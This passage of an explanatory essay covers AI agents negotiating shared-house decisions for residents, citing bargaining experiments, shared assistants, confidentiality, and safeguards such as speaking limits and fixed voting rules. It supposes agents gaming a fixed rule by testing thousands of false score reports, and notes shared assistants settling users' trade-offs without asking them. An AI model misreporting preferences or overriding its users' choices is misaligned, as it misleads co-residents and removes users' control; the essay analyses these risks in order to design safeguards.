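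In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain, and groups of language models achieved up to 62%. The models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer, but other people rejected those offers more often. Specialised programs that calculated each offer's odds of acceptance did best, achieving 74 to 80% across the different versions, although they made selfish offers, many of which were refused.

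Every group contained only one kind of player, so the study can't show what happens when a generous agent meets a selfish one. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently. Still, generosity that works well among similar agents could disadvantage a resident whose housemates have bought tougher agents.

### One assistant for everyone

The residents could avoid a contest between agents by sharing a single assistant. No resident would then have a better representative than another, but the assistant would have to settle every conflict itself, without separate agents to speak for each resident.

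Du found that a shared assistant usually chooses how to trade off its users' ratings without asking them. Even when the users explicitly left the trade-off to the model, different models recommended different options from the same ratings. If the residents tell their assistant to "do whatever is fair", the result may therefore depend on which company's model they use.

Yang and colleagues point out that a shared assistant must also keep track of who said what and who may know it. One resident might tell the assistant in confidence that her knees are getting worse. The assistant should give this weight when it compares the plans, but it can't fully explain why it recommends the lift without revealing what she said. Separate agents have this problem too, but each has only one person's secrets to protect.

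### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Giving everyone the same agent would remove the kind of advantage that Project Deal found. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions related proposals to provide a basic agent to anyone who needs one and to create a credential that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credential suits a marketplace, where people can choose whom to trade with, but not a house whose residents must all decide together.

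Even with equal models, a resident who knew how to instruct her agent would keep most of her advantage, because the choice of model mattered less in the Gemini experiment than any other difference in the table. The house could give every agent the same instructions about tone and let each resident control only what her agent asks for.

**Limits on speaking.** Anthis and colleagues assigned message length and speaking order at random, so they have good evidence that both affect the result. Giving all messages the same length and rotating the order should therefore help, though they didn't test either remedy. They also suggest a speaking budget, under which an agent might speak up to ten times, whenever it chooses, and note that its effects are also unknown. If the budget covered several decisions, an agent could save its turns for the ones that matter most to its principal, much as voters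 can save credits in quadratic voting. But limits on length don't stop an agent from refusing to compromise.

The agents could use the discussion to share information and draft new plans, and leave the choice to a fixed rule that the residents had picked beforehand. The rule would use each resident's own scores, so a long speech would matter only if it changed somebody's mind. Models can apply such a rule, since those in Du's tests applied a specified one without error. But none of these studies compared a fixed rule with a Policy Writer, so the argument for a fixed rule is based mostly on reasoning.

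A fixed rule also makes exaggeration more tempting. A terrace supporter might never work out which false report would win her the terrace, but her agent could test thousands in a second. If agents submit the scores, the house needs a rule that limits what they can gain by lying, such as a fixed supply of credits across many decisions. Each resident should also see her agent's scores before they count, so that she can correct them if, for example, the agent has underestimated how badly she needs the lift.
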